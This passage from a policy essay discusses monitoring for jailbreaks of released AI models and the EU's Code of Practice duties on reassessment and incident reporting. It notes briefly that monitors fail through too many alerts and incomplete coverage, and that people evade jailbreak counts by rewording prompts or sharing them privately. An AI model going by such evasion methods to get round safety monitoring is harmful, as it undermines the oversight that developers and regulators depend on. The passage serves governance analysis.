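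*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists too many alerts and incomplete coverage among the ways a monitor can fail. People who reword a jailbreak each time would escape this count, as would private groups that keep their prompts to themselves. The company would also have to compare text across millions of private conversations, which many users would dislike even if a program did it.

None of this works for a downloaded model. The developer could count altered copies on Hugging Face instead, but it couldn't withdraw the weights if its safety claim stopped holding. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore ask whether the claim would still hold if its assumption about users were false. OpenAI partly did this when it tested fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss.

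The European Union already expects some developers to keep reassessing their models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If the results warrant it, they must widen the assessment or repeat it in full. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission and national authorities, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains.

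Several of these duties would help with community hazards. Developers must review their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. They might have reason to think so if a safeguard has become much less effective, which could include a jailbreak filter that a forum keeps defeating. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model also counts, so an event at one company can oblige another to review its framework. Developers also use what they learn after release to update the list of risks for the next assessment.

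This comes close to a claim that lapses, but a serious incident is a late signal for harm that builds up over months. The code also applies to few developers. Its chairs wrote, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. A small team that publishes an image model, or one programmer who releases an agent, would probably fall outside it. The chairs also worried that staff at the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules, were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to watch developments at the frontier of AI, and they asked for a unit to do it.
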